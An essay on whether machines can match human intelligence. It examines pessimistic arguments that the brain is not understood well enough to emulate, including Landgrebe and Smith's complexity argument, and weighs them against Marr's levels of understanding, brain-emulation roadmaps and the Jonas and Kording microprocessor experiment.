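# Can machines be made as intelligent as humans? The pessimistic and optimistic positions on emulating the brain

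## What the question asks

The founding question of artificial intelligence is whether people can build a machine as intelligent as a human, and much of the argument is about the brain. The brain is the only thing known to produce human intelligence, so a builder can try to copy it, take ideas from it, or ignore it. Many who doubt that such machines are near argue that neuroscientists do not know how the brain works. Others reply that a builder needs to know only some of its working principles. Part of the disagreement arises because both sides use "emulate", "intelligence" and "understand" in several senses.

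### Possible, feasible, and when

"Can machines be as intelligent as humans?" combines three questions. The first is whether such a machine is possible in principle, meaning that nothing in logic or the laws of nature rules it out. The second is whether people could build one in practice, with knowledge and resources they might plausibly get. The third is when they might build it.

Even if such machines are possible, the other two questions remain open. In their 2008 roadmap, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that a physics simulation tracking every particle in a brain would plausibly reproduce whatever the brain does, even if thought depended on quantum effects. But such a simulation is hopeless as a plan for building anything.

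The usual argument that machines could match human intelligence rests on the physical Church–Turing thesis. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite list of rules and never runs out of memory, and the thesis is that such a machine can compute anything that a physical process can compute. If what a brain does is a computation in this sense, a computer could in principle do it too, though Sandberg and Bostrom add that this would not make the computation feasible. The physical thesis is also broader than the original Church–Turing thesis, which covers only what a person can work out by following step-by-step instructions. Even the original has no proof, as Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) point out in *Are people smarter than machines?*, and Alan Turing did not think it was the kind of statement one tries to prove. Maguire, Moser and Maguire also allow that humans may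 have abilities that no rule-following machine has, which leaves a gap in the argument, though they know of no counterexample to the original thesis.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) put these questions separately to 67 experts, asking about computers capable of subjective experience. That is a different topic from human-level intelligence, but the questions have the same structure. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such computers are possible in principle and a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one. The median probabilities of one being created were 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The gap between 90% and 73% has little to do with physics, since participants mentioned regulation, a deliberate decision not to build such systems, technical difficulty, and an earlier catastrophe as reasons they might never be created. These estimates deserve little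 weight because, as Caviola and Saad warn, the sample probably leans towards people who already find digital minds plausible.

Ignorance about the brain suggests that nobody can copy one yet, and perhaps that nobody will for a long time. But it gives little reason to think a copy is impossible, because what physics allows does not depend on what neuroscientists know so far.

### Intelligence and consciousness

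In this report, human-level intelligence means the ability to do the range of intellectual tasks that people do, about as well as they do them. Caviola and Saad similarly define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks, though their definition leaves out tasks that nobody pays for. Both definitions are about performance, and neither includes consciousness, the capacity for subjective experience, such as what it feels like to see red or have a toothache.

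Suppose a system passes every test of ability. It proves theorems, learns an unfamiliar job in a week, and comforts a grieving stranger, all as well as a capable person would. By the definition, it has human-level intelligence. Whether it feels anything is a separate question, which more tests of ability may never answer.

Copying a brain would not obviously settle whether a machine can be conscious either. The central claim of *A theory of neural emulators* (2024) is that a sufficiently detailed model of a brain must have all the brain's capacities, including conscious states, although nobody knows how detailed it has to be. *Replication Ethics* (2017) cautions, by contrast, that a working computer model of a human brain need not be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, the doctrine that a mental state consists in the role it plays, whatever material plays it. People who disagree about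 functionalism can still agree on whether a machine can perform the same tasks as a human.

Maguire and colleagues challenge the definition's reliance on ability, arguing that no finite number of questions can show what process produces a system's answers. In their proof, an examiner wants to know whether a sealed box answers every yes-or-no question correctly. The examiner asks a finite number of questions, gets correct answers, and passes the box. But a second box could give the same answers as the first to every question except one that the examiner didn't ask, which it gets wrong. The examiner would ask it the same questions, get the same answers, and pass it too, so every examiner misjudges some box. Maguire and colleagues conclude that the debate about general intelligence should give way to asking how useful machines are at particular tasks.

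The proof is fine, but it rules out only certainty. Schools and employers also judge people on finite samples, and everyone who has passed an exam would have failed some question the examiner left out. "About as well as people do" means a comparable rate of success over a broad range of tasks, which a broad sample can estimate. The objection is still a reason to be wary of narrow samples.

### The parts of a brain

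A neuron is a nerve cell that takes in signals from other cells and sends out its own. The human brain has an estimated 86 billion of them, according to OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog. A neuron usually signals with a spike, or action potential, which is a brief electrical pulse that travels along the cell's fibre. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses differ in strength and can strengthen or weaken with use, which is a large part of how brains learn. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) wrote in his book *Vision* that a brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as cells. For a human brain, that is roughly a million billion connections.

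A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. Researchers make it from dead tissue by chemically preserving the brain, cutting it into extremely thin slices, imaging them and tracing the cells from slice to slice. The map shows how cells are connected, but researchers mostly have to use recordings of living animals to learn how a given cell behaves when signals arrive.

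### Emulating, simulating, imitating, borrowing

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, use Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation of a system gives the same outputs as the original, given the same inputs and starting conditions. An emulation also does this, by reproducing the original's internal causes and effects at a chosen level of detail. Whole brain emulation is the attempt to emulate an entire brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues define as at least 90% of its neurons.

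The roadmap from the Future of Humanity Institute has a formal version. Describe the original system by a state $x(t)$ that changes step by step under a rule $f$, given inputs $I$, and that produces outputs by a rule $g$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A model with its own state $X(t)$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$ simulates the system if its outputs stay within some tolerance of the original's. It emulates the system if, in addition, $F = f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken strictly, this definition is too demanding for any brain model, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the model no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard: the model's error must be smaller than the brain's own background noise, so that the model does something the brain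 might equally well have done.

What counts as an emulation under these definitions depends heavily on the phrase "at some chosen level of detail". A program that emulates an old computer normally reproduces its processor and memory and ignores the voltages in its circuits, but it may have to model the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect. Nobody yet knows whether a brain emulation could leave out comparable physical details or would have to model them.

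Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate simulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation would have the memory, or would report that it had none. Zanichelli and colleagues class the diary model as a simulation, but it contains no model of a brain, so a separate word, imitation, is useful for systems that copy only behaviour. Builders can also borrow principles, using an idea about how brains work in a machine that doesn't copy anyone. The result is usually called brain-inspired AI.

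Recognising a face shows the difference. A woman sees her former schoolteacher on a railway platform and says his name, though he is twenty years older and wearing a hat.

An emulation of her brain would have counterparts of her neurons and synapses. If it were given the same light that reached her eyes, spikes would run through the model much as they ran through her brain, until it produced the teacher's name. It would also share her failings, so if she tends to mistake the teacher for his brother, the emulation would too, for the same reason.

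A simulation could be much coarser. The modeller might represent her visual system as a few dozen regions with adjustable levels of activity, and tune those levels until the model names the photographs she can name and hesitates where she does. Some parts of the model would correspond to parts of her brain, but it could get from picture to name by different steps.

A programmer can imitate her without any neuroscience by training a program to predict her answers from a long record, such as ten thousand photographs with what she said on seeing each one. If the program is shown a photograph of a cousin whom she knows well but who never appeared in the record, it can only guess what she would say.

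The engineer who borrows principles works from general facts about how brains see, not from the details of this woman's brain. Cells early in the visual pathway respond to small patches of the scene, and later cells combine their signals. The engineer builds layers of simple artificial units on the same plan and trains their connections on millions of labelled faces. The finished system may recognize far more faces than she can, but it may also fail on pictures she would find easy.

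Human-level intelligence is defined by ability, so the definition doesn't favour any of these routes. Only an emulation is judged by whether it reproduces the brain's inner workings. Maguire and colleagues, however, use "emulate" to mean matching or exceeding human capacity, and "simulate" to mean imitation that succeeds up to a point. When they doubt that machines can emulate people, they are therefore talking about ability, not brain models.

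### Three ways of understanding a brain

"Understand" is the hardest of these words to define. The standard approach comes from Marr, who argued that one has to explain any information-processing device at three levels. His example was a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the computational theory, which covers what the device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether they are split into two piles and paid for separately. Buying an item and returning it for a refund should bring the expense back to zero. Together these conditions define addition, so the task determines what the machine must compute, whatever its internal workings. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) stress this "why", which investigators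 can answer only by looking beyond the mechanism to the environment where it has to work.

The next level down is representation and algorithm, which is the procedure. The register might hold numbers as decimal digits, add the rightmost column and carry, or it might work in binary with different steps. The lowest level is the hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register, though the two have nothing physical in common. Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children, that used a standard algorithm to play unbeatable noughts and crosses.

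Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had earlier listed four levels rather than three, with a separate level for the mechanisms that carry out an algorithm. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, proposed an update to reflect thirty years of change in computing and neuroscience. The levels are only loosely connected, so a researcher can know a great deal at one and very little at another. Marr and Poggio, for example, worked out a theory of how the two eyes' images yield depth, and a procedure for computing that depth. When experiments on human vision convinced them that the brain does not use that procedure, they replaced it and kept the theory.

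For the woman on the platform, understanding at the top level means knowing what her brain has to extract from the image (an identity that stays the same through changes of light, angle, age and hat) and why that is useful. At the middle level it means knowing the procedure, such as whether she compares separate features or the face as a whole. At the hardware level it means knowing which neurons and synapses carry out the procedure. Marr put spikes and synapses at this level, and a connectome belongs there too, so a complete connectome of her visual system could leave a researcher with no idea what procedure the system runs. Marr compared trying to understand perception by studying only neurons to trying to understand bird flight by studying only feathers.

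The complaint that nobody understands the brain needs to specify a level of understanding, and the level that matters depends on how one tries to build the machine. Someone who wants to emulate a brain needs to know its hardware in enormous detail but, if Sandberg and Bostrom are right, needs only a modest grasp of what that hardware achieves. An engineer who wants to borrow principles from the brain needs to know the task it performs and the procedure it uses, but does not need to know most of the wiring.

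Marr also used the levels to answer the popular objection that a computer could never do what a brain does because brains work in parallel and computers work one step at a time. He replied that this is a difference of algorithm, and that a programmer can rewrite any parallel procedure as a serial one. The serial version may run far too slowly to be useful, but that is a concern about feasibility.

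### The Dartmouth conjecture and the two positions

The classic claim that thinking machines are possible predates Marr's levels. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) made it in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They proposed a two-month study by ten men in the summer of 1956, based on the conjecture that someone could in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

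"In principle" makes this a claim about possibility. A few lines later the proposers turned to practical matters. They thought the main obstacle was less the speed and memory of computers than people's inability to write programs that made full use of them, and they expected a carefully chosen group to make a significant advance on at least one of their problems in a single summer. The conjecture does not mention the brain, though networks of model neurons appear further down as one of seven topics. It also leaves open whether the precise description should be of the task, the procedure or the brain tissue. The conjecture calls for a description, but one may not always be necessary. The engineer's face recogniser learned from examples, without anyone first having to write down how to tell one face from another.

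The two positions differ over how much of the brain someone has to understand before a machine can match it. The pessimistic position is that nobody understands brain function well enough to emulate it, so machines of human-level intelligence are distant or impossible. These are separate claims, and evidence that such machines are distant does not show that they are impossible. The optimistic position is that principles taken from the brain are enough to build a machine of human-level intelligence, without a full account of the brain. It includes no estimate of when such a machine will be built.

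## The argument that the brain is not understood well enough

The pessimists' worry that the brain is not understood well enough is as old as AI research. In a review of early AI forecasts, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy quotes Newquist's 1994 account of the first AI researchers, who wondered how they could get a machine to think like a human if they did not know how humans think. Most of them expected to overcome this difficulty within a few years.

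### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A machine as intelligent as a human must reproduce how the human brain works.
2. Nobody can reproduce how the brain works without understanding it.
3. Nobody understands the brain well enough, and nobody will soon.

The conclusion is that nobody can build a machine as intelligent as a human now, and nobody will soon.

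The argument is valid, meaning that anyone who accepts the premises has to accept the conclusion. Let $H(t)$ mean that people can build such a machine at time $t$, $R(t)$ that they can reproduce how the brain works, and $U(t)$ that they understand it. For every time $t$ up to some date $T$, the premises are

$$H(t) \rightarrow R(t), \qquad R(t) \rightarrow U(t), \qquad \neg U(t).$$

If people could build the machine before $T$, they could reproduce the brain's workings and would therefore understand them, which contradicts the last premise. Hence $\neg H(t)$ for every $t$ up to $T$. A pessimist who says "not yet" sets $T$ at about the present, and one who says "never" sets no limit on $T$. The later $T$ is, the longer the other two premises have to hold. Someone who says "never" must therefore show that people will never find a way to build the machine without reproducing the brain's workings.

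The argument is also valid only if "understand" means the same thing throughout. The second premise is plausible if the word means knowing the brain's hardware, synapse by synapse, because nobody can copy parts they have not measured. The third is plausible if it means having a theory of what the brain computes and how. But if the meaning changes in this way between the premises, the conclusion does not follow, because copying something may not require a theory of how it works. A locksmith, for example, can copy a key from its outline without knowing how the pins in the lock work.

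The pessimist has to choose between two meanings of "understanding". If it means knowing the brain's hardware, the third premise is a claim about measurement that better instruments could overturn. If it means having a theory of how the brain works, the second premise is that nobody can copy a brain without such a theory, which advocates of whole brain emulation deny.

### Not yet

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, defended the mildest form of the argument in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He was replying to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecast for 2029 had just made headlines. Such forecasts often rely on Moore's law, the observation that computing power grows exponentially. Winfield answered that computing power is only a raw material. Building a cathedral takes a lot of marble, but it also takes a design and the know-how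 to carry it out.

Winfield also thought that engineers would have to design a robot's body and its software together, and that they did not know how. Adult intelligence takes years of development and nurture, so even a robot built with the right potential might not reach it in time. Machines also could not yet learn something and apply it to a completely different problem, as humans can. Winfield expected researchers to need whole new theories of intelligence and development, but his confident claim covered only the next fifteen years.

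The cathedral comparison is a good answer to forecasts based on hardware alone, but it has less to do with the brain than it seems. Winfield argues that we lack a design for an intelligent robot, and engineers might come up with one without learning it from neuroscience.

Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, had tied the missing design to the brain in a 2006 article in the magazine *Skeptic*. His target was Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot handheld computer, who had founded a company to reach human-level AI by applying neuroscience. Kassan objected that neuroscience has no unifying theory: "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it." He added that the brain kept looking harder. In thirty years the estimated number of neurons had risen from between three and ten billion to 100 billion, and glial cells, which researchers had taken for mere scaffolding around the neurons,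 had turned out to do more. (Finding out that a problem is bigger than it looked is still progress in understanding it.)

Kassan's complaint is about gaps in the theory of how the brain works rather than gaps in knowledge of its wiring. It therefore counts more against Hawkins, who wanted to build on the brain's principles, than against someone who wants to copy a brain one cell at a time.

Kassan's conclusion is about machines in general, so he also has to rule out approaches that don't copy the brain. He argues that programs built from hand-written symbols cannot cope with ordinary language. For example, a committee might refuse a group a parade permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. The grammar is the same in both cases, so readers work out who "they" are from what they know about committees and protesters. The Cyc project, begun in 1984, tried to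 give a computer such knowledge by having people type it in, and in 1995 a former leader of the project said that it was generally viewed as a failure. This was a fair case against hand-written knowledge in 2006, but language models, which learn from text, now handle such sentences routinely, and their developers built them without copying a brain.

### Not within any practical time

Kassan estimates that the human cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about a thousand trillion synapses, and that each would take at least ten thousand numbers to describe. A program with only one line of code per synapse would be 25 million times as long as Microsoft Windows, which had about 40 million lines. Big software projects fail more often than small ones, so he puts the chance of finishing this one at "effectively zero". At the usual rate of programming mistakes, the program would contain about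 20 trillion errors.

The arithmetic is right, but a brain model would not need that much code. A programmer can write the rule for a synapse once and have the computer apply it to every synapse, with the differences between synapses stored as data. Kassan acknowledges this but calls the distinction between program and data unimportant. It matters a good deal, because his failure rates and error counts are for code that people write, and nobody would write the data by hand. But somebody would have to measure the data, and ten thousand numbers for each of a thousand trillion synapses is an enormous amount to measure. The scale makes it doubtful that anyone will soon record a brain in that much detail, but it is a poor reason to think that nobody could program the model.

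Kassan's better evidence is the worm *C. elegans*, which has just over three hundred neurons and about seven thousand synapses. Biologists had studied it for some forty years and mapped its whole nervous system, but he wrote that nobody had made a computer model of that system. The roboticist Rodney Brooks later used the same example. Hundreds of people had worked on the worm in the thirty years since its wiring diagram appeared, yet OpenWorm was a project to simulate it from the bottom up whose members did not think they were even halfway there. Brooks concluded that a simulated human brain is "quite a way off", which is more careful than "effectively zero". Slow progress on the worm doesn't show how long a human brain would take, because researchers might have to repeat the same labour for every larger animal, or they might be missing something that they need to find only once.

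### Never

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that human-level machines are impossible, and that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company and trained in medicine and biochemistry, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Slightly shortened, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
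2. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. Therefore nobody can emulate it, and artificial general intelligence is impossible.

This has the same structure as the three-premise argument, and it uses "understand" only to mean having a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. The word's meaning therefore doesn't shift between understanding the hardware and understanding the theory.

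By "complex" they do not mean merely complicated. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), who reviewed the book, lists their seven marks of a complex system:

- its parts and boundaries change over time;
- it has different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways;
- all the basic physical forces are at work in it together;
- nobody can predict its path by averaging over its possible states;
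- a steady supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium;
- its interface with its surroundings keeps changing;
- it is chaotic.

Familiar examples are the weather and the stock market.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they deny that people can ever write down the equations that describe it. In *Why AI will never rule the world*, Dormehl (2022) asked whether a detailed enough understanding of the brain would make a copy possible. Landgrebe said that perfect knowledge of every molecule probably would, but that he thought such knowledge scientifically impossible.

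Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, doubt the physical Church–Turing thesis, but their main point is that it would not help even if it were true. To simulate a brain from physics, someone would need the equations and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the environment. They do not deny that a computer could run the model if someone had it. By "impossible" they mean that people cannot find out enough to build the model, so their objection is about feasibility, although they extend it to all future time.

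The 2026 paper rests the formal case on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, for some quantity, if the average over one long history equals the average over many histories at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith borrow a counterexample from Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The average growth per round across many players, and the growth for one player over time, are

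$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05, \qquad \sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949.$$

Average wealth therefore rises by 5% a round while a typical player loses about 5%. If everyone starts with £100, after a hundred rounds the expected wealth is about £13,000, but a player with as many wins as losses has about 50 pence.

A machine learning program adjusts itself to make few errors on its training examples. In theory, a low error rate on later examples is guaranteed only if they come from the same probability distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings never supply a fixed distribution, so good results in training and testing do not guarantee good results in the future.

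But the lack of a guarantee does not make success impossible. People also have no guarantee that what they have learned will work in new circumstances. The gamble also weakens the argument. It is non-ergodic, yet its rule is a complete mathematical model, from which anyone can predict that nearly every player will go broke. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. If so, being non-ergodic is not enough to prevent modelling, and they need to show which of the other marks of complex systems, or what combination of them, does.

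In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) notes that "cannot be modelled" might mean either that nobody now knows a method or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith claim the latter, and their example of such impossibility is the halting problem, the task of telling for any program whether it will ever stop. There is a proof that no program can do this. Rapaport objects that for brains they offer only a survey of known methods that fail and the opinion of physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg that no better ones will be found. Physicists might have been equally pessimistic about modelling motion before Newton and Leibniz developed calculus.

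Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection. They argue that the missing mathematics would have to be a bigger discovery than calculus, and they compare a human-level machine to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport answers that a perpetual motion machine would contradict known physical laws, while a human-level machine would only be extremely difficult to build. He is right. The need for a discovery bigger than calculus is a reason to expect a long, possibly very long, wait, but it doesn't show that such a machine can never be built.

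### Building without a model

Engineers often build things they cannot fully model. Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that resist mathematical analysis include steam engines and computers, both of which people have built. To return to Winfield's comparison, medieval masons built cathedrals with know-how and rules of thumb long before anyone had a mathematical theory of how an arch carries its load.

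Landgrebe and Smith have conceded part of this. They told critics that engineers need a way to test a machine, though not necessarily a mathematical one. Their example of something nobody has modelled mathematically was the friction of a braking tyre. They still insist that a machine can at most approximate some of what a complex system does.

The steam engine casts doubt on their premise that emulating the brain is the only route to an intelligent machine. The engine's builders could tinker until it pumped water because they could see whether it pumped. If people can likewise build an intelligent machine by trying designs and testing what they can do, they may never need a model of the brain. The example does not refute the claim that an emulation needs a model, since a steam engine does not emulate anything.

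Language models are the nearest case so far. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2019) used conversation as the test. It argued that the behaviour found in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can implement such a model, and artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. People now hold long conversations with language models every day. Landgrebe and Smith class these systems as partial models, which capture such things as mostly correct syntax. Their later paper, *Why machines do not understand* (2023), compares the best possible machine emulation of the human mind to a weather forecast, which partially emulates the weather. But once they accept that partial models are possible, nobody can tell how good such models can get without building some.

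### Exact prediction and equal ability

Landgrebe and Smith argue, in a passage from their book that Rapaport quotes, that even an approximation of a complex system must fail because its results drift away from reality exponentially fast. This drift would ruin a forecast of what a particular brain will do next week, but a model could drift and still have the brain's abilities. A model of the woman on the railway platform might, within minutes, be thinking about lunch while she is thinking about her train, and it could still recognise her old teacher. Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker standard for emulation allows for such drift.

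Simon uses hurricanes to distinguish copying a particular person from building a machine with human-level intelligence. Predicting where and when one particular hurricane will reach land is very hard, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes in general do. Someone who wants to live on as a computer copy may need the accuracy required to predict a particular hurricane, but a machine can have human-level intelligence without being as complex as a human.

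Rapaport uses driving as an example. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable, so a self-driving car matches them if it has fewer serious accidents.

Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence partly as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and they think people have this ability even in complex surroundings. Simon doubts that people have it to the degree the argument requires. The best tools for coping with hurricanes, for example, are computer models, which are only roughly right. If rough models are enough for coping, machines can have them too. Otherwise, people do not cope with hurricanes either.

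In reply to Rapaport, Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever demanded perfection. They say that nobody has any idea how to emulate human intelligence, or even that of a foraging parrot, at any level of exactness. But this describes present ignorance, so it supports only the claim that such emulation is not yet possible. Their denial is also hard to reconcile with a passage Rapaport quotes from their book, which calls inexact predictions insufficient for a machine meant to replace people in complex tasks.

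### What would count against each premise

The first premise is that a human-level machine must reproduce how the brain works. A machine that did the full range of human intellectual tasks by quite different means would disprove it. Brooks has doubts about when human-level machines will arrive, but he accepts that they may not need to work much like a human. Until someone builds one, the relevant evidence is how well machines unlike brains do on broad tests.

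Landgrebe and Smith warn that those tests can mislead. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that some of the answers were in models' training data. Leading models scored above 70% on that test, but only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it first appeared. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap is because the newer test is harder, and that a bad test cannot show that an ability is absent. Some of the flaws lowered scores by causing correct solutions to be rejected.

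They also predict that, when tests are properly renewed, machines will fail on sequences of text absent from their training data. Read literally, this is already false, because almost any long prompt is a sequence nobody has written before, and language models answer such prompts all the time. To make the prediction worth testing, they would have to specify how far a task must differ from the training data.

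A working copy of a nervous system would be evidence against the second premise if the people who built it from scans and recordings could not explain how it produces behaviour. A copy of a worm's nervous system would be enough as a first case, though a sceptic could still doubt that the method extends to humans. If researchers had all the measurements they wanted and their copies still failed for lack of a theory, that would support the premise.

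The evidence that would count against the third premise depends on what "understand" means. Rapid improvement in mapping and recording brains would answer a pessimist who means hardware, while one who means theory would need to see an account of the brain's procedures that correctly predicts new experiments. Landgrebe and Smith's version is easier to refute in principle because it covers every complex system. One predictive model of a system with all seven marks, accurate enough for an engineer to rely on, would be a counterexample. NASA's recent asteroid missions, which Simon mentions as a sign that people find good enough approximations when they want them badly enough, are weak evidence about brains because a spacecraft's path has few of the seven marks.

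## How much is understood about how the brain works

The third premise is that nobody understands the brain well enough, and nobody will soon. One way to test this is to ask how hard it is to work out what any information-processing device is doing, starting with devices much simpler than a brain. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a small program he had put on the computer at the University of Manchester. Anyone who gave it a sixteen-figure number got another number back within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict the reply to an untried number, and doubted that even a thousand years would be enough. If the figures were decimal digits, trying every possible number at two seconds each would take more than 600 million years.

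### Turing's Wager

Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because machines obey fixed laws of behaviour and people do not. He replied that nobody could know that people do not obey such laws, since failing to find them does not show that there are none. His program followed exact rules, which he had written himself, and an observer could watch it for centuries without discovering them. When Michael Polanyi claimed at Manchester in 1949 that a machine can be fully specified and a mind cannot, Turing used the same example and answered that nobody had specified the mind yet.

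Later writers used the program to make a more pessimistic argument, now known as Turing's Wager. They reasoned that if a small program would take a thousand years to work out, the brain must take far longer, because its calculations are far more complicated. Copeland and Proudfoot (2023), in *Turing's Wager?*, point out that Turing never made this argument and show that it is invalid.

The mistake is to assume that a more complicated device always takes longer to work out. Copeland and Proudfoot suspect that Turing's program was a cipher, perhaps a simulation of the German army's Tunny machine, which he had helped to break during the war. Tunny turned each letter into five binary digits and combined them with five more from a set of rotating wheels, which moved on after every letter. The settings of a ten-wheel version would have needed only 403 of the 40,000 or so binary digits of storage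 that the program used. The designers of a cipher do all they can to stop an observer from working it out. Brains did not evolve to keep neuroscientists out, so researchers might work out a brain sooner than a much smaller cipher. (They might also take longer, since brains did not evolve to be easy to read either.)

Turing's observer also saw only the numbers going in and coming out, whereas neuroscientists can use scanners and electrodes to measure what happens inside a brain. Someone who could measure voltages inside the Manchester computer as it ran could have ruled out many programs. Defenders of the wager reply that such measurements only help to test a hypothesis, which somebody has to think of first, and few people have a precise hypothesis about abilities such as understanding speech. This is a better argument than the wager itself, and researchers can test it on a device that engineers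 already understand.

### A chip as a laboratory animal

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that ran the Apple I and other early home computers. It has 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches. Another team, Visual6502, had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the circuits through a microscope and traced every connection, much as researchers make a connectome. That team then wrote a simulation exact enough to run old video games.

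Jonas and Kording could therefore record every switch and every voltage, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They chose three games as the chip's "behaviours", *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, but studied only the games starting up because the simulation was so slow.

Engineers know what the methods should have found. The chip reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add two numbers, decodes it to select the circuits needed, carries it out, and moves on to the next. Small stores called registers hold the numbers, and a separate unit does the arithmetic.

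Jonas and Kording first examined the chip's wiring. An earlier analysis had grouped transistors in part of the chip by their connections, as researchers sort neurons into cell types. Some groups corresponded to functions, such as holding a value from one clock tick to the next. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflected the surrounding circuits, and they did not reveal how the chip computes.

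Next they removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to one part of a brain. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. Removing some of the rest stopped only one game, such as Donkey Kong, even though these transistors do simple jobs, such as addition, that any game might use. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in an animal might wrongly conclude that the cells were specialized for one behavior.

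Jonas and Kording also measured tuning, meaning how a unit's activity varies with something outside it. A few transistors switched on much more often when the last pixel on the screen had a particular brightness. The researchers looked closely at five of these, and none had any direct role in setting the brightness.

Other methods gave results that looked much like brain data. The activity of any two transistors was only weakly correlated, as is often true of neurons, yet treating the transistors as independent gave very bad predictions of how groups of them behaved. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over patches of the chip, they saw rhythms resembling brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation.

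Two methods did a little better. Granger causality tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal. It correctly found that the decoder affects certain status bits, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. Those are real features of the chip, but identifying them does not explain how it runs a program.

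In Marr's terms, Jonas and Kording had complete data on the hardware but could not work out the procedure from it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), which re-examines the experiment using Marr's levels, notes that the methods failed to recover the chip's instruction set, the list of basic operations from which programmers build everything else.

The experiment tested whether good data and standard analysis lead to understanding, and for this chip they did not. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, concluded from it that "we are far from duplicating the brain with electronics", but that does not follow, since the Visual6502 team had already duplicated the chip from its wiring.

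### Is the comparison fair?

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison between a brain and a computer chip "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in their responses, have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and change their connections as they learn. A chip can run any number of programs, while in a brain, he said, the software is the hardware. He did not think methods for understanding one should work on the other.

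Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences between the chip and a brain make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of part and no randomness, and the experimenter can access every part of it. If a method fails on the chip, it is hard to see why it would succeed on a brain.

Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. A chip's adding circuit does the same job for every program, so it has no lasting connection with the pixels or gorilla in a particular game. But a cell in the visual part of the brain may respond to the same feature for years, which makes its tuning better evidence of what it does. Jonas and Kording accept that studying tuning is arguably more justified in brains, because brain areas are more specialised, though they warn that some specialisation may be an illusion.

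They also applied the methods less cleverly than a good experimenter would. They acknowledge that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had been running a short program that repeated one kind of sum. They ran whole games because neuroscientists cannot load a simple program into an animal. But neuroscientists can intervene in other ways. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically targeted neurons. Researchers have used it to implant false memories. Such an experiment shows what a group of cells causes, not only what its activity correlates with.

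Intervention still doesn't supply a theory by itself. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) returned to the same chip and disturbed single transistors to see which others changed. Over one short stretch of activity, only about 300 of some 36,000 transistor pairs had a causal link. A list of those links describes the hardware more reliably, but someone would still have to work out what the circuit is for.

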